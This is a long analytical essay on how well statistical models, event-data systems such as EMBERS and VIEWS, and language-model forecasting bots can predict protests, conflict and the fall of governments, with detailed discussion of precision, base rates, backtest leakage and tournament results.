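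Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, let more than 14,000 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. They randomly assigned many of the participants to eight groups, and each person could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. All eight groups started with the same songs and no downloads, but different songs became hits, and one song ranked first in one group and 40th in another.

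No one could have predicted those differences from information about the songs, because the songs were identical. Chance differences in early downloads grew as people followed each other's choices. Quality still mattered, since the best songs seldom did very badly and the worst seldom did very well. Revolutions may be similar, with underlying conditions ruling out some outcomes but leaving many others to chance.

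Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, studied cascades on Twitter. They tried to predict how widely posts would spread, using a huge amount of data on the posts and the people who wrote them. Their best models explained less than half of the variation. In simulations, even small errors in measuring a post's appeal considerably lowered the highest accuracy possible.

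Prediction gets easier once a cascade is under way. In *Can cascades be predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) predicted which Facebook photos that people had already shared five times would reach ten shares. About half did, so guessing would have been right half the time. Their model was right about 80% of the time, and the speed of the first shares was one of the most useful clues.

These numbers do not transfer directly to revolutions. Joining a protest can get a person killed, a risk that sharing a photo does not carry. No one records private opposition to a dictator the way Facebook records every share. Both differences suggest that revolutions are harder to predict than photo sharing. But a government usually needs to know only whether a regime will fall, which may be easier to predict than the exact size of a crowd.

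A forecast can also be useful despite a low score. Ben, the imaginary forecaster whose list of three risky countries included the right one, would score only about 0.25 on the scale used in the Fragile Families Challenge. Limits on predictability of this size would prevent confident predictions of revolution, but forecasts could still be useful.

The Facebook result implies that protests may become fairly predictable only after they have started to spread, which may leave governments little time to respond. In Petrograd in 1917, crowds brought down the Romanov dynasty in four days. Three days before it fell, the British ambassador cabled London: "Some disorders occurred to-day, but nothing serious."

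### What more data could and could not settle

More data would have reduced some of the uncertainty about the Petrograd revolution. The regiments that normally protected the Tsar were at the front, and most of their replacements were inexperienced recruits who sympathized more with the civilians around them. Anyone with access to army records could have known this. It was harder to discover whether the recruits would refuse to fire, but informers in the barracks might have learned something about their mood.

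Other causes were close to pure chance. On 23 February, people were queuing for food because of rumours of a shortage, 20,000 workers were in the streets because their employer had locked them out, off-duty soldiers were looking for amusement, and women were leaving their factories to celebrate Women's Day. Together they formed a crowd that nobody had planned. The Tsarina thought they would probably all have stayed at home if the weather had been very cold. Better data in January could not have revealed any of this, though an observer might have noticed some of it a few days ahead.

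An unmade decision is harder to classify. Suppose ten countries look equally stable, and an analyst gives each a 10% chance of upheaval this year. Perfect information about the public would show that mass protests are certain in two of them and impossible in the other eight. In each of those two, the regime will fall if the army's commander refuses to fire on the crowd. Neither commander has decided, and each is equally likely to fire or refuse.

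The best possible forecast is then 50% for two countries and 0% for the other eight. This improves the analyst's expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.05, a large gain. Spying can't remove the remaining error while the commanders are undecided.

But the commanders' choices may be partly predictable. One may have refused to fire on civilians before, and the other may have relatives in the presidential guard. If such facts let the analyst correctly assign probabilities of 80% for one and 20% for the other, the expected score falls to 0.032. Such facts can therefore reduce uncertainty about a decision that hasn't been made, though some will remain until the commander decides. Brenner argues more broadly that chance and choice limit what any forecaster can do, including an AI system.

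Forecasts can also change the events they describe. Kuran warned that announcing a country's high revolutionary potential might start a revolution by showing people how many others shared their views, or prevent one by prompting the government to act. A secret forecast would avoid the first effect, but it could still prevent the revolution if an ally passed it to the ruler. The analyst's correct forecast would then look like a false alarm.

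## How well do statistical models pick out where and when governments will fall?

Jack Goldstone, the sociologist who argued that scholars should have foreseen the revolutions of 1989, also helped build a model that tests such claims more rigorously. The CIA funded the work through the Political Instability Task Force, a long-running academic project to identify the countries most at risk of collapse. Its members compared countries that fell into crisis with similar countries that stayed calm, rather than starting from a few famous revolutions.

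Their model is mainly useful for judging where trouble is likely. Later systems use daily news to forecast when it will come. They have forecast protests and continuing wars well, but have done much less well with the sudden changes that surprise governments.

### The Task Force model

Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, tried to forecast the onset of instability two years ahead in every country with more than half a million people. They counted civil wars, genocides and what they called adverse regime changes, which include sharp moves away from democracy, revolutionary takeovers and the contested break-up of a state. Iran's revolution and the end of the Soviet Union both count. They found 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003 in about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year), a rate of 1.9%.

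This definition differs from political upheaval. It includes civil wars that the government survives. It excludes peaceful transitions to democracy, including the fall of several communist governments in 1989 and presumably Tunisia's in 2011. It would also exclude most coups in which one dictator replaces another, since the country is no less democratic afterwards. The model's record is therefore better evidence about predicting state crises in general than about predicting the fall of dictators.

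Because onsets are rare, the team used the case-control method, which medical researchers use to study uncommon diseases. For each onset, they randomly chose three countries in the same region that were stable at the time. If an African country fell into crisis in 1969, for example, they compared it with three African countries that had no instability from 1965 to 1971, using data on all four from 1967. This gave them 117 onsets and 351 stable cases. They drew two more sets of stable cases to check that the results did not depend on which ones were chosen.

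They tried a large number of possible predictors and kept four:

| Input | Comparison | Odds of an onset |
|---|---|---|
| Regime type | Partial democracy with factionalism, against full autocracy | 37 times higher |
| Conflict nearby | Major armed conflict in four or more neighbouring states, against fewer | 22 times higher |
| Infant mortality | Country at the 75th percentile worldwide, against the 25th | 6.6 times higher |
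| Discrimination | State discriminates heavily against a minority, against not doing so | 1.9 times higher |

Regime type was the strongest of the four predictors. A partial democracy holds competitive elections, but they are not fully free or its political institutions are weak. Factionalism means that rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all, as in Thailand before the 2006 coup. The true figure could be anywhere from about 14 to 101, rather than exactly 37, but even 14 would be a large effect.

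The political scientist James Vreeland objected that coders look partly at low-level violence when they decide whether a country has factionalism, so the model might be using violence to predict violence. To test this, Goldstone and colleagues added direct measures of protest and violence to the model. The effect of regime type hardly changed, which is a good answer to the objection.

Many popular explanations of instability, including ethnic diversity, oil exports, inequality and inflation, added nothing to the forecasts. The team also tried neural networks, which can find more complicated patterns, but they did not do substantially better than a simple regression with four inputs.

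### What "over 80% accuracy" means

Goldstone and colleagues report that the model correctly classified about 82% of the onsets of instability and about 82% of the stable cases in matched samples. The researchers chose those samples so that a quarter of the cases were onsets, but onsets make up under 2% of cases in the world as a whole.

They also ran a more realistic test, covering 1995 to 2004. For each year, they estimated the model again using only earlier data and ranked every country that was not already in crisis. If they treat the riskiest fifth of countries as alarms, the results for all ten years are:

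| | Onset two years later | No onset |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm (riskiest fifth) | 18 | 233 |
| No alarm | 3 | 992 |

The model flagged 18 of the 21 onsets (86%) and raised no alarm in 992 of the 1,225 stable cases (81%). Both rates are over 80%, as claimed. But an onset followed only 18 of its 251 alarms, a precision of about 7%, or about 13 false alarms for every correct one.

Overall, the model classified 81% of the 1,246 country-years correctly. Predicting no event in every country-year would have been correct 98% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model forecasts rare events.

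A better comparison is with the base rate. Onsets occurred in 21 of the 1,246 country-years, or 1.7%, so a country on the list faced about four times the average risk. Only 0.3% of the country-years off the list had an onset, so the risk on the list was about 24 times the risk off it. That is a large difference for a model with only four inputs, but it would barely change the Brier score. Giving every country the base rate would score 0.0166, while giving 7.2% to every country on the list and 0.3% to the rest would score 0.0158.

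In the paper's matched samples, 87% of the country-years in the riskiest tenth had an onset two years later. In its worldwide test, the riskiest tenth contained about 125 country-years and 14 onsets, or 11%. As an estimate of the chance that a high-risk country will collapse, 87% is therefore about eight times too high.

A stricter cut-off produces fewer false alarms but misses more onsets. Ward and colleagues (2013), in *Toward a new generation of conflict prediction*, give figures for a test with 33 onsets:

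| Raise an alarm when the forecast exceeds | Onsets caught, out of 33 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 30% | 3 | 26 | 10% |
| 10% | 15 | 256 | 6% |
| 5% | 21 | 508 | 4% |

No row of this table would satisfy an official who wants to catch most onsets and trust most alarms.

### What such a list is good for

The Task Force model would have given an analyst about 25 countries to watch each year, with an onset in roughly two of them. A 7% chance of an onset is too low to justify evacuating an embassy, but an agency could reasonably use the list to decide which countries need another analyst, more language training or an up-to-date evacuation plan. Jack Davis had such cheap preparations in mind when he compared strategic warning to fitting good locks.

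The list also gives analysts a better starting point. Someone assessing a factional partial democracy could begin at 7% or 11% instead of 1.7%, then adjust for what they know about the army and the opposition. The list can't replace that knowledge, because the model doesn't account for, say, whether a president is ill.

The count of false alarms makes the list look somewhat worse than it is. The inputs change slowly, so the same countries tend to stay on the list for years. If a country appeared every year from 1996 and fell into crisis in 2002, the test would count most of those appearances as false alarms, though a planner might well have found them useful. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half of the countries entering the riskiest tenth have an onset within five years. This is consistent with the worldwide test, because an 11% risk each year means about a 45% chance of at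 least one onset in five years.

For the same reason, the list is nearly useless for predicting when a government will fall. Using data from four years before an onset instead of two reduced the model's accuracy only from about 82% to 75%, so the model is measuring a lasting condition, close to what Kuran meant by a brittle regime.

### How the model has aged

The test for 1995–2004 was less independent than it looks. The researchers estimated the model's weights using only earlier data, but they had chosen the four inputs by studying the whole period up to 2003. An analyst in 1994 would not have known which four to pick. The team added four of the 21 onsets only after building the model, and three of those four were in countries on the list, which is encouraging but a very small sample.

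Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that the model's predictive power varied a great deal over time. It peaked in 1995–2004, the period its creators had used to validate it, and the model performed relatively poorly in more recent years. The 7% precision therefore comes from the model's best decade, and a government using it later should have expected lower precision.

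Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings were not enough to explain the decline, even though they took place in autocracies and the model assigns the lowest risk to full autocracies. They concluded that the causes of instability change over time, so a model that fits one period may not fit the next.

Another possible cause is overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its data that do not recur. Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, suspect that several earlier models were overfitted, particularly those with many inputs. They built a simpler model that uses type of government, infant mortality and the number of years since the country's last crisis, and tested it on years they had not used to build it.

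They scored the model by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly its average precision across all possible cut-offs. The one-year version scored 0.108. Onsets occurred in 2.0% of their country-years, so random guessing would have scored about 0.02. The model did about five times better than chance, but most of its alarms would still have been false. The fourfold improvement in the Task Force's test was on a different measure, but the two results suggest a similar level of skill.

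Baillie and colleagues also point out that the original Task Force model can no longer produce forecasts because nobody has updated its measure of discrimination since 2009.

Nonviolent uprisings have been harder still to forecast, and they include some of the cases that most embarrassed intelligence agencies. *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?* (Chenoweth and Ulfelder, 2015) compared four theories of why people rise up: they have grievances, their society is modernising, they have the resources to organise, or the political system gives them an opening. Models based on political openings did best. Chenoweth and Ulfelder then combined the strongest predictors from all four theories to forecast major uprisings in 2011 and 2012, with mixed results. They took this as a sign that such uprisings depend more on what people choose to do than on a country's underlying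 conditions. When Bowlsby and colleagues re-examined this work, they found problems similar to those of the Task Force model.

### Following the news: ICEWS

Forecasters might be able to predict the day of a protest from event data, but not from infant mortality. In 2007 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began funding the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) to use such event data. *Stepping into the Future*, by Ward, Metternich and colleagues, describes the system's task as predicting rebellion, insurgency, ethnic violence, and domestic and international crises. ICEWS covered about two dozen countries in the US military's Pacific Command area and typically made a forecast for each country and month.

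In 2011 the magazine Wired criticised ICEWS for missing the Arab Spring. The political forecasting blog Predictive Heuristics noted in *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013) that the system covered only Asia at the time. It could hardly have forecast a revolution in Tunisia, so the criticism was unfair to the modellers. It was fairer to their sponsors, who had chosen one region to watch and were then surprised by events in another.

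Wider coverage might not have been enough. Chiba and Gleditsch (2017) added event data to a civil war model based on inequality and political grievances. The combined model predicted civil war better than event data alone, but adding events improved the original model only modestly, and not in every sample tested.

### Forecasting protests: EMBERS

The best evidence on timing comes from EMBERS, a system that IARPA funded to forecast protests in ten Latin American countries, because few political forecasting systems have been tested so strictly. From November 2012, EMBERS emailed IARPA its forecasts before the events happened. MITRE, an independent research organisation, scored the forecasts every month against a list of protests that its analysts compiled from newspapers.

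*'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that collected tweets, news, blogs, exchange rates, event data and figures on the use of Tor, software that hides people's identity online. Five separate models searched these sources for different signs of unrest. One looked for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. Another started with a few words such as "protest" and "march" and learned new ones from tweets that contained them, which later allowed it to detect Venezuelan anger about a toilet paper shortage. The system combined the models' results into about 40 alerts a day, each giving a date, a city, the group expected to protest, their reason and a probability.

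Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, report the scores:

| | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average lead time | 3.9 days | 7.5 days | 9.8 days |
| Precision | 59% | 94% | 87% |
| Share of protests forecast | 80% | 65% | 79% |

The 87% precision is not directly comparable with the Task Force model's 7%, because protests are far more common than state crises. The ten countries had hundreds of protests every month, so even a poor forecaster would often have been right. The scoring was also fairly lenient. An alert with the wrong date or the wrong group of protesters could still match a real protest. Such errors lowered only a separate quality score, on which EMBERS narrowly missed IARPA's target each year. Lead time was measured to the day newspapers reported the protest, rather than the day it happened.

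Muthiah and colleagues offer a fairer comparison, testing EMBERS against a simple model that assumed recent months would repeat themselves. In 2013, EMBERS made almost twice as many forecasts that were right in every detail. It also predicted more of the protests that were unusual for their country, which suggests skill.

Much of this skill came from reading announcements. Unions, parties and student groups have to publicise a big demonstration if they want people to come, so a system that scans enough notices will detect it in advance. Lead times were much shorter with social media alone than with news and blogs alone, but social media were more useful for catching protests that the other sources missed.

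EMBERS did worse on protests that nobody had announced in advance. In June 2013 a rise in bus fares set off the largest protests in Brazil's recent history. EMBERS missed the start but correctly forecast that the protests would grow and spread. About 68% of its alerts in that period came from the model that searched for announcements. As with the Facebook photos, prediction became easier once the spread had begun.

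Two other failures occurred because EMBERS had trouble recognising dates. It missed the sudden increase in protests in Brazil in March 2015, when about a million people demanded the removal of President Dilma Rousseff. Its engineers had recently changed the software that recognises dates, and the new version handled Portuguese badly. In Mexico, EMBERS predicted nationwide protests for 1 December 2014, but not their size or which cities they would affect. Protesters had been writing the date as "#1Dmx", which the software could not read. Better software could fix both problems, and today's language models would probably have recognised the hashtag as a date.

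Muthiah and colleagues expect some forecasting problems to remain even with better software. They distinguish planned protests from spontaneous ones, where the anger is known but the trigger is not. Many unpopular price rises and videos of police brutality never start a movement, and the researchers had no reliable way to tell which would. They doubt that anyone could forecast the start of something as unusual as the rise of the Islamic State, though models might track its growth afterwards.

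EMBERS also forecast protests but not their consequences. In early 2014 it closely tracked the demonstrations against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, including their spread from the city of San Cristóbal to the rest of the country, but Maduro stayed in power. A government worried about his fall would have needed to know whether the army would stay loyal, which a count of protests could not show.

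### Roadblocks in Bolivia

A study by Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti (2026), *From Seasonality to Semantics*, suggests that timing is hard to predict even for common events. They tried to forecast, one to seven days ahead, whether protesters would block any of six major Bolivian roads. Their system combined calendar patterns with automated analysis of news headlines. They tested it on 1,762 days between August 2021 and June 2026, using only information from earlier days for each forecast.

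Protesters blocked at least one of the roads on about 40% of days, so these blockades were much easier to forecast than a revolution. The system's AUC was 0.68 for forecasts one day ahead, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Its Brier score was 0.220, which is better than the score of about 0.24 from always forecasting the base rate. For forecasts seven days ahead, the AUC fell to 0.58.

With a cut-off chosen to balance missed roadblocks against false alarms, the system caught 78% of the days with roadblocks, and 51% of its alarms were correct. An alarm every day would have been correct about 40% of the time. With a higher cut-off, 66% of alarms were correct, but the system caught only 20% of roadblock days. Relative to the base rate, these alarms were less informative than the Task Force's list, though a far larger share of them were correct.

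Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti found that the news improved on a model that used only the calendar. But headlines alone were no better than chance, and a standard statistical model that knew only when past roadblocks had occurred ranked the days better than their system did, both one day and seven days ahead. They prefer their own system because its probabilities were more reliable, which is a good reason for a haulage company to use it when planning routes. But the result also shows that much of what can be predicted about unrest comes from its recent history.

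### Why continuing violence is easier to forecast than onset

The two best-known systems forecast violence rather than the fall of governments. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), from the Peace Research Institute Oslo and Uppsala University, publishes forecasts every month of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. The Conflict Alert System (CAST) forecasts battles, bombings and attacks on civilians up to six months ahead. It belongs to ACLED, a non-profit that pays about 150 researchers to record political violence around the world.

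According to The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict* (2026), the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the EU's diplomatic service have adopted VIEWS, while UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry use CAST. But Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UNDP, told the magazine that his team finds such models useful only where conflict is already under way, and that all of them appear unreliable for predicting the onset of a new one.

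A model can do very well overall and still be useless for predicting the onset of war, which is when warning is most needed. Suppose that 20 of 100 countries are at war, and that over the next year two of these wars end and two of the 80 peaceful countries go to war. A forecaster who predicts no change will be right about 96 of the 100 countries. The forecaster will identify 18 of the 20 countries at war at the end of the year, with a precision of 90%, but will miss both new wars.

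Real conflicts are persistent enough that a forecaster can get many predictions right by copying last year's list. Katayoun Kishi, ACLED's chief data scientist, told The Economist that past conflict is the best predictor of future conflict. VIEWS forecast that Ukraine, Israel and Palestine, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria would have the most battle deaths in 2026, as ReliefWeb reported in *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026*. Those forecasts may help aid agencies decide how much food and medicine to send, but the names would have surprised nobody. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which uses VIEWS as the benchmark for a rival model, reports that 77 countries each had at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025.

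*The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example of this dependence on the past. For the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 small areas along the border between Kenya and Somalia, and its forecast looked like a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. Only seven areas had that many deaths. ShapeFinder, a rival model presented in the paper, predicted eight such areas. This is a single example chosen by a competitor, so it doesn't show how common the tendency is.

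Onsets are hard to predict partly because there are few to learn from. The Task Force had 117 usable onsets from almost half a century, whereas EMBERS had data on hundreds of protests a month. A country at peace also provides few of the signals that event-data models rely on, since there are no battles to count. The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion?* (2023) makes a similar point about countries outside the "conflict trap", which have no recent history of violence.

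Another reason, according to Scognamillo, is that the data often don't capture what sets off a crisis. He argues that rising inequality may matter less than a change in how people see it. This resembles Kuran's argument about hidden preferences and implies that adding more economic statistics will not help much.

*Early warning and fundamentals* (2025), a newsletter from ACLED, which runs CAST, calls for an end to "pretending we accurately predict conflict". It separates short-term warning, which relies on close monitoring and is what CAST is for, from attempts to predict new wars years ahead. It calls predicting exact timing a "fool's errand" and gives the example of Robert Mugabe, Zimbabwe's ruler, whose death or overthrow people predicted for almost 30 years.

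ACLED is right about timing, but the newsletter's claim that nobody has ever predicted anything surprising about conflict is too strong. EMBERS predicted unusual protests better than a simple model did, and the Task Force's list was useful in its best decade. The Mugabe example is also weaker than it seems. A forecaster could reasonably have given him a 5% chance of falling each year, which amounts to about a 79% chance of falling at some point in 30 years.

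Even a perfect forecast of violence would not show whether a government will fall. After more than a decade of war in Syria, a model could easily have predicted more fighting there in 2024, but the surprise was that Assad's army stopped resisting.

### Predictions made afterwards

It is much easier to build a model that picks out past upheavals than one that forecasts new ones. A column in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, described an index of the 25 countries most vulnerable to an uprising, based on political freedom, corruption, food prices and internet use. The spreadsheet for the index dates from 24 February 2011, after Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, had resigned and Libyans had begun to revolt. Its top ten included Egypt and Libya, but also Russia, Uzbekistan, Azerbaijan and Venezuela, whose governments all survived the year.

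The Task Force's test and the Bolivian study are more trustworthy than this, because the researchers hid later data from their models and counted failures as well as successes. But they already knew how events had turned out when they designed the models, and they could have dropped any design that did badly. The EMBERS researchers did not have this advantage, because IARPA received their alerts before anyone knew the outcome. VIEWS also publishes its forecasts in advance, so outsiders can check them.

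Commercial claims are usually harder to check. Lockheed Martin, which coordinated work on ICEWS, advertises iCAST (unrelated to ACLED's CAST), a forecasting tool that combines more than 80 models to cover 167 countries six months ahead. The company says iCAST is over 90% accurate, but it does not report how often the events occurred or how many alarms were false, and the claim means very little without those figures. Tikuisis, Carment and Samy built a model for 25 countries that was also usually more than 90% accurate, yet they found its precision and recall too low and too inconsistent. Crises occurred in about 6% of the periods they studied, so a forecaster who never predicted one would have been 94% accurate.

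Single successes are also weak evidence. The Economist reports that CAST correctly predicted two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in the Brazilian state of Ceará in July 2023. But CAST makes so many forecasts that some will be exactly right by luck, and criminal groups were already fighting in Ceará.

Some companies say their software foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but nobody can tell skill from luck without published scores for all their forecasts, including the invasions they predicted that never came. A buyer should ask for a complete list of past forecasts, each with a date and a probability. RAND, an American think tank, used its new forecasting system to give Iran's regime a 20% chance of collapsing or being replaced by the end of 2026, a forecast that will soon be easy to check.

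## How well do language models forecast political events?

The Task Force model and EMBERS could forecast only the kinds of events their builders had chosen. Estimating the odds that a particular president would leave office by the end of the year would have required building another model. A language model can attempt nearly any question a person can put into words, and can use news reports to do so. During 2026 the best systems built on language models became about as accurate as top human forecasters in public tournaments. Very few tournament questions are about governments falling, though, so these results are weaker evidence about forecasting upheaval than they seem.

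### From a question to a probability

A language model's training data contain nothing about events after a cutoff date, so developers connect the model to a program, called a scaffold or harness, that searches for news and gives it the results. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces the usual design to a 2024 study by Halawi and others. In this design, the model writes search queries, the program collects articles and ranks them by relevance, and the model uses the most relevant ones to estimate a probability.

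To forecast whether a president will leave office by 31 December, an AI system might break the question into smaller ones, such as whether the army is divided and whether parliament has set a date for an impeachment vote. Cassi's system, one of the most accurate, works roughly this way, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). It writes sub-questions and search queries, and discards old or irrelevant articles. Several language models then make forecasts, and another analyses their reasoning to produce the final forecast.

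The system also needs a base rate, here the share of presidents in similar positions who left office within a similar period. Language models have an advantage at this stage because they read quickly. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that a language model can do a week of a human forecaster's research in half an hour. For a question about Ethiopia, a system from the company Preseen read election results in Amharic from the electoral board's PDFs. De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

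The forecasting website Metaculus publishes the instructions it gives its own bots for yes/no questions. Before stating a probability, the model must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. Metaculus also tells the model that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome".

A model can give different answers to the same question, so developers usually run it several times, or run several models, and take the average or the median. If five runs give 4%, 6%, 7%, 10% and 40%, the median is 7%. Using the median keeps one bad run from distorting the forecast, but the run that gave 40% may have been the only one to find an important article.

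A developer with enough past forecasts can recalibrate the system by comparing its probabilities with what happened. Mandel and Barnes corrected the Canadian analysts' overcautious forecasts in the same way.

Like the analysts in Mandel's experiment, language models also often give probabilities that don't add up. Lee and colleagues note that a model's probabilities for a candidate losing by April and losing later may not total 100%, even when no other outcome is possible. The winner of one Metaculus tournament reduced such errors by asking about neighbouring possibilities at the same time. For the president, a system could ask for the probability of leaving in each remaining month and of staying all year, then scale the answers to total 100%.

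A forecasting bot's design now matters more than it did in early 2025, when one of Metaculus's own bots won the site's bot tournament with a simple design. By spring 2026, Metaculus had no bot in the top ten, and the winner ran several kinds of search in parallel and combined repeated forecasts.

### Training on the past without leaking the answer

Developers can also train a model to forecast by giving it questions whose outcomes they know. A program scores each forecast against the outcome, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to high-scoring forecasts more likely.

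Lee and colleagues describe several difficulties with this method. One is that an outcome is a noisy guide to the right probability, and this problem is much worse for rare events. Suppose each of ten unrelated regimes has a 10% chance of falling this year. There is a 35% chance that none will fall, and a model trained on those ten questions would then get a perfect score by answering 0% every time. The model would need many similar cases to learn to answer 10%, and there have been few revolutions.

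Another difficulty is that a model's training data may include the outcome it is asked to forecast. A model trained on text from 2025 can't truly forecast the fall of Assad in December 2024, because that text covers it. This matters most in a backtest, in which researchers ask a system to forecast past events as if they had not happened yet.

Search results can also reveal the answer to a model. Researchers restrict searches to articles dated before the question, but a page with an old date may contain newer text. A profile of Assad from November 2024 that an editor updated a month later might call him Syria's former president. According to Metaculus's review *AI forecasting in 2026*, leaks made up 1.65% of search results in one backtest. If a system read 50 articles for each question and each had a 1.65% chance of containing a leak, 56% of its forecasts would have access to at least one.

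Flaws like these undermined several claims in 2024 that language models had nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. Some of the studies behind those claims also used too few questions, according to Lee and colleagues. Researchers have since built frozen collections of old documents for backtesting, including one with about 20,000 documents per question. It is safer to collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, as IARPA did with EMBERS and as all the tournaments below do.

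### The tournament record

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). A year earlier, a single AI system, made by the British start-up Mantic, had finished in the top ten.

However, the Cup is a weak test of who forecasts better. It has only about fifty questions, and luck affects who wins, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) points out. De Neufville compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

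FutureEval, another Metaculus contest, is more rigorous. Each season, ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots, which can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so that they can't qualify through luck on the shared ones. It then combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes/no questions, and compares the two teams:

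| Season | Professionals' average lead (points per question) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The points are logarithmic, so a 20-point lead on a yes/no question means that the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did, such as 61% instead of 50%. A lead of 0.26 points is the difference between 50.1% and 50%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer's about 94% of the time.

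Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by a wide margin, 12.08 points a question, so a government that bought an ordinary system could not expect the results of the ten best bots.

Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. If so, almost anyone should soon be able to get tournament-quality forecasts.

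### ForecastBench and the market price

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Software generates "dataset questions" from sources such as share prices and ACLED's conflict records. "Market questions" come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price is roughly the traders' estimate of the event's probability.

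In the summer of 2024, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 on ForecastBench (lower is better). The best ordinary language model scored 0.122, about the same as the combined forecast of the general public. In July 2026, the institute that runs ForecastBench announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with the superforecasters. Cassi's system was the most accurate and ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI system to do so under its own name. The differences were small enough to be due to chance.

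Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the human forecasts dated from July 2024. The institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. The objection about dates doesn't apply to FutureEval, in which people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Good Judgment also noted that the human forecasters had worked largely alone, although the Good Judgment Project had shown that teams do better. It cited Metaculus's statement that Metaculus's own professionals led "by a large margin", but that was no longer true by the spring.

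A second objection matters more for political surprise. ForecastBench shows its entrants the market price, so a system can do well on market questions by staying close to it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, worked out what copying would score. On the scale below, 100 is perfect and higher is better:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
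| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found none that clearly beat the price. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and they probably added some information that the price didn't contain, since others had singled them out before Dominus ran the tests.

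A government worried about a surprise will often have no market price to start from, because traders seldom bet on an upheaval that hardly anyone expects. The score of 51.5, which would make language models nearly useless in such cases, is too pessimistic because the models tested lacked the tools that the tournament systems use to look for evidence. The FutureEval bots, which nearly matched the professionals without having their forecasts to copy, are better evidence of what a good system can do.

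The market questions were also fairly easy. About half had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders already considered them nearly settled.

### How much of this is about politics?

FutureEval covers 17 subjects, from geopolitics and elections to sport and cryptocurrencies. Metaculus breaks down its spring results by type of question but not by subject, so they don't show how the bots did on geopolitics alone. A breakdown by subject would have had tiny samples, because the professionals answered only 99 questions, about six per subject on average. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to go public.

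The bots did slightly better than the professionals on questions with a numerical answer but trailed them by 2.51 points on yes/no questions, the form that a question about a regime's survival would usually take. Metaculus warns against reading much into this breakdown, since there were only 63 yes/no questions.

ForecastBench has a similar limitation, because its overall scores mix dataset questions from ACLED with others about share prices and economic statistics. Conflict records also mostly cover violence that has already begun, which VIEWS and CAST can forecast fairly well. Good Judgment complains that even the market questions include one about whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup.

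A purely political comparison is under way in the United States. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts from experts, Metaculus and three AI companies. Because Bright Line Watch studies the health of American democracy, the results should show more about political judgement than a question about Tesla does, but little about revolutions abroad.

AI systems that forecast well across so many subjects probably have some skill at politics too. The more serious doubt is whether superforecasters are a good standard of comparison. An AI system may well be as good as a superforecaster at predicting a coup or an uprising, but nobody has shown that superforecasters predict these events well, because tournaments include too few questions about them.

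### RAND's 20% for Iran

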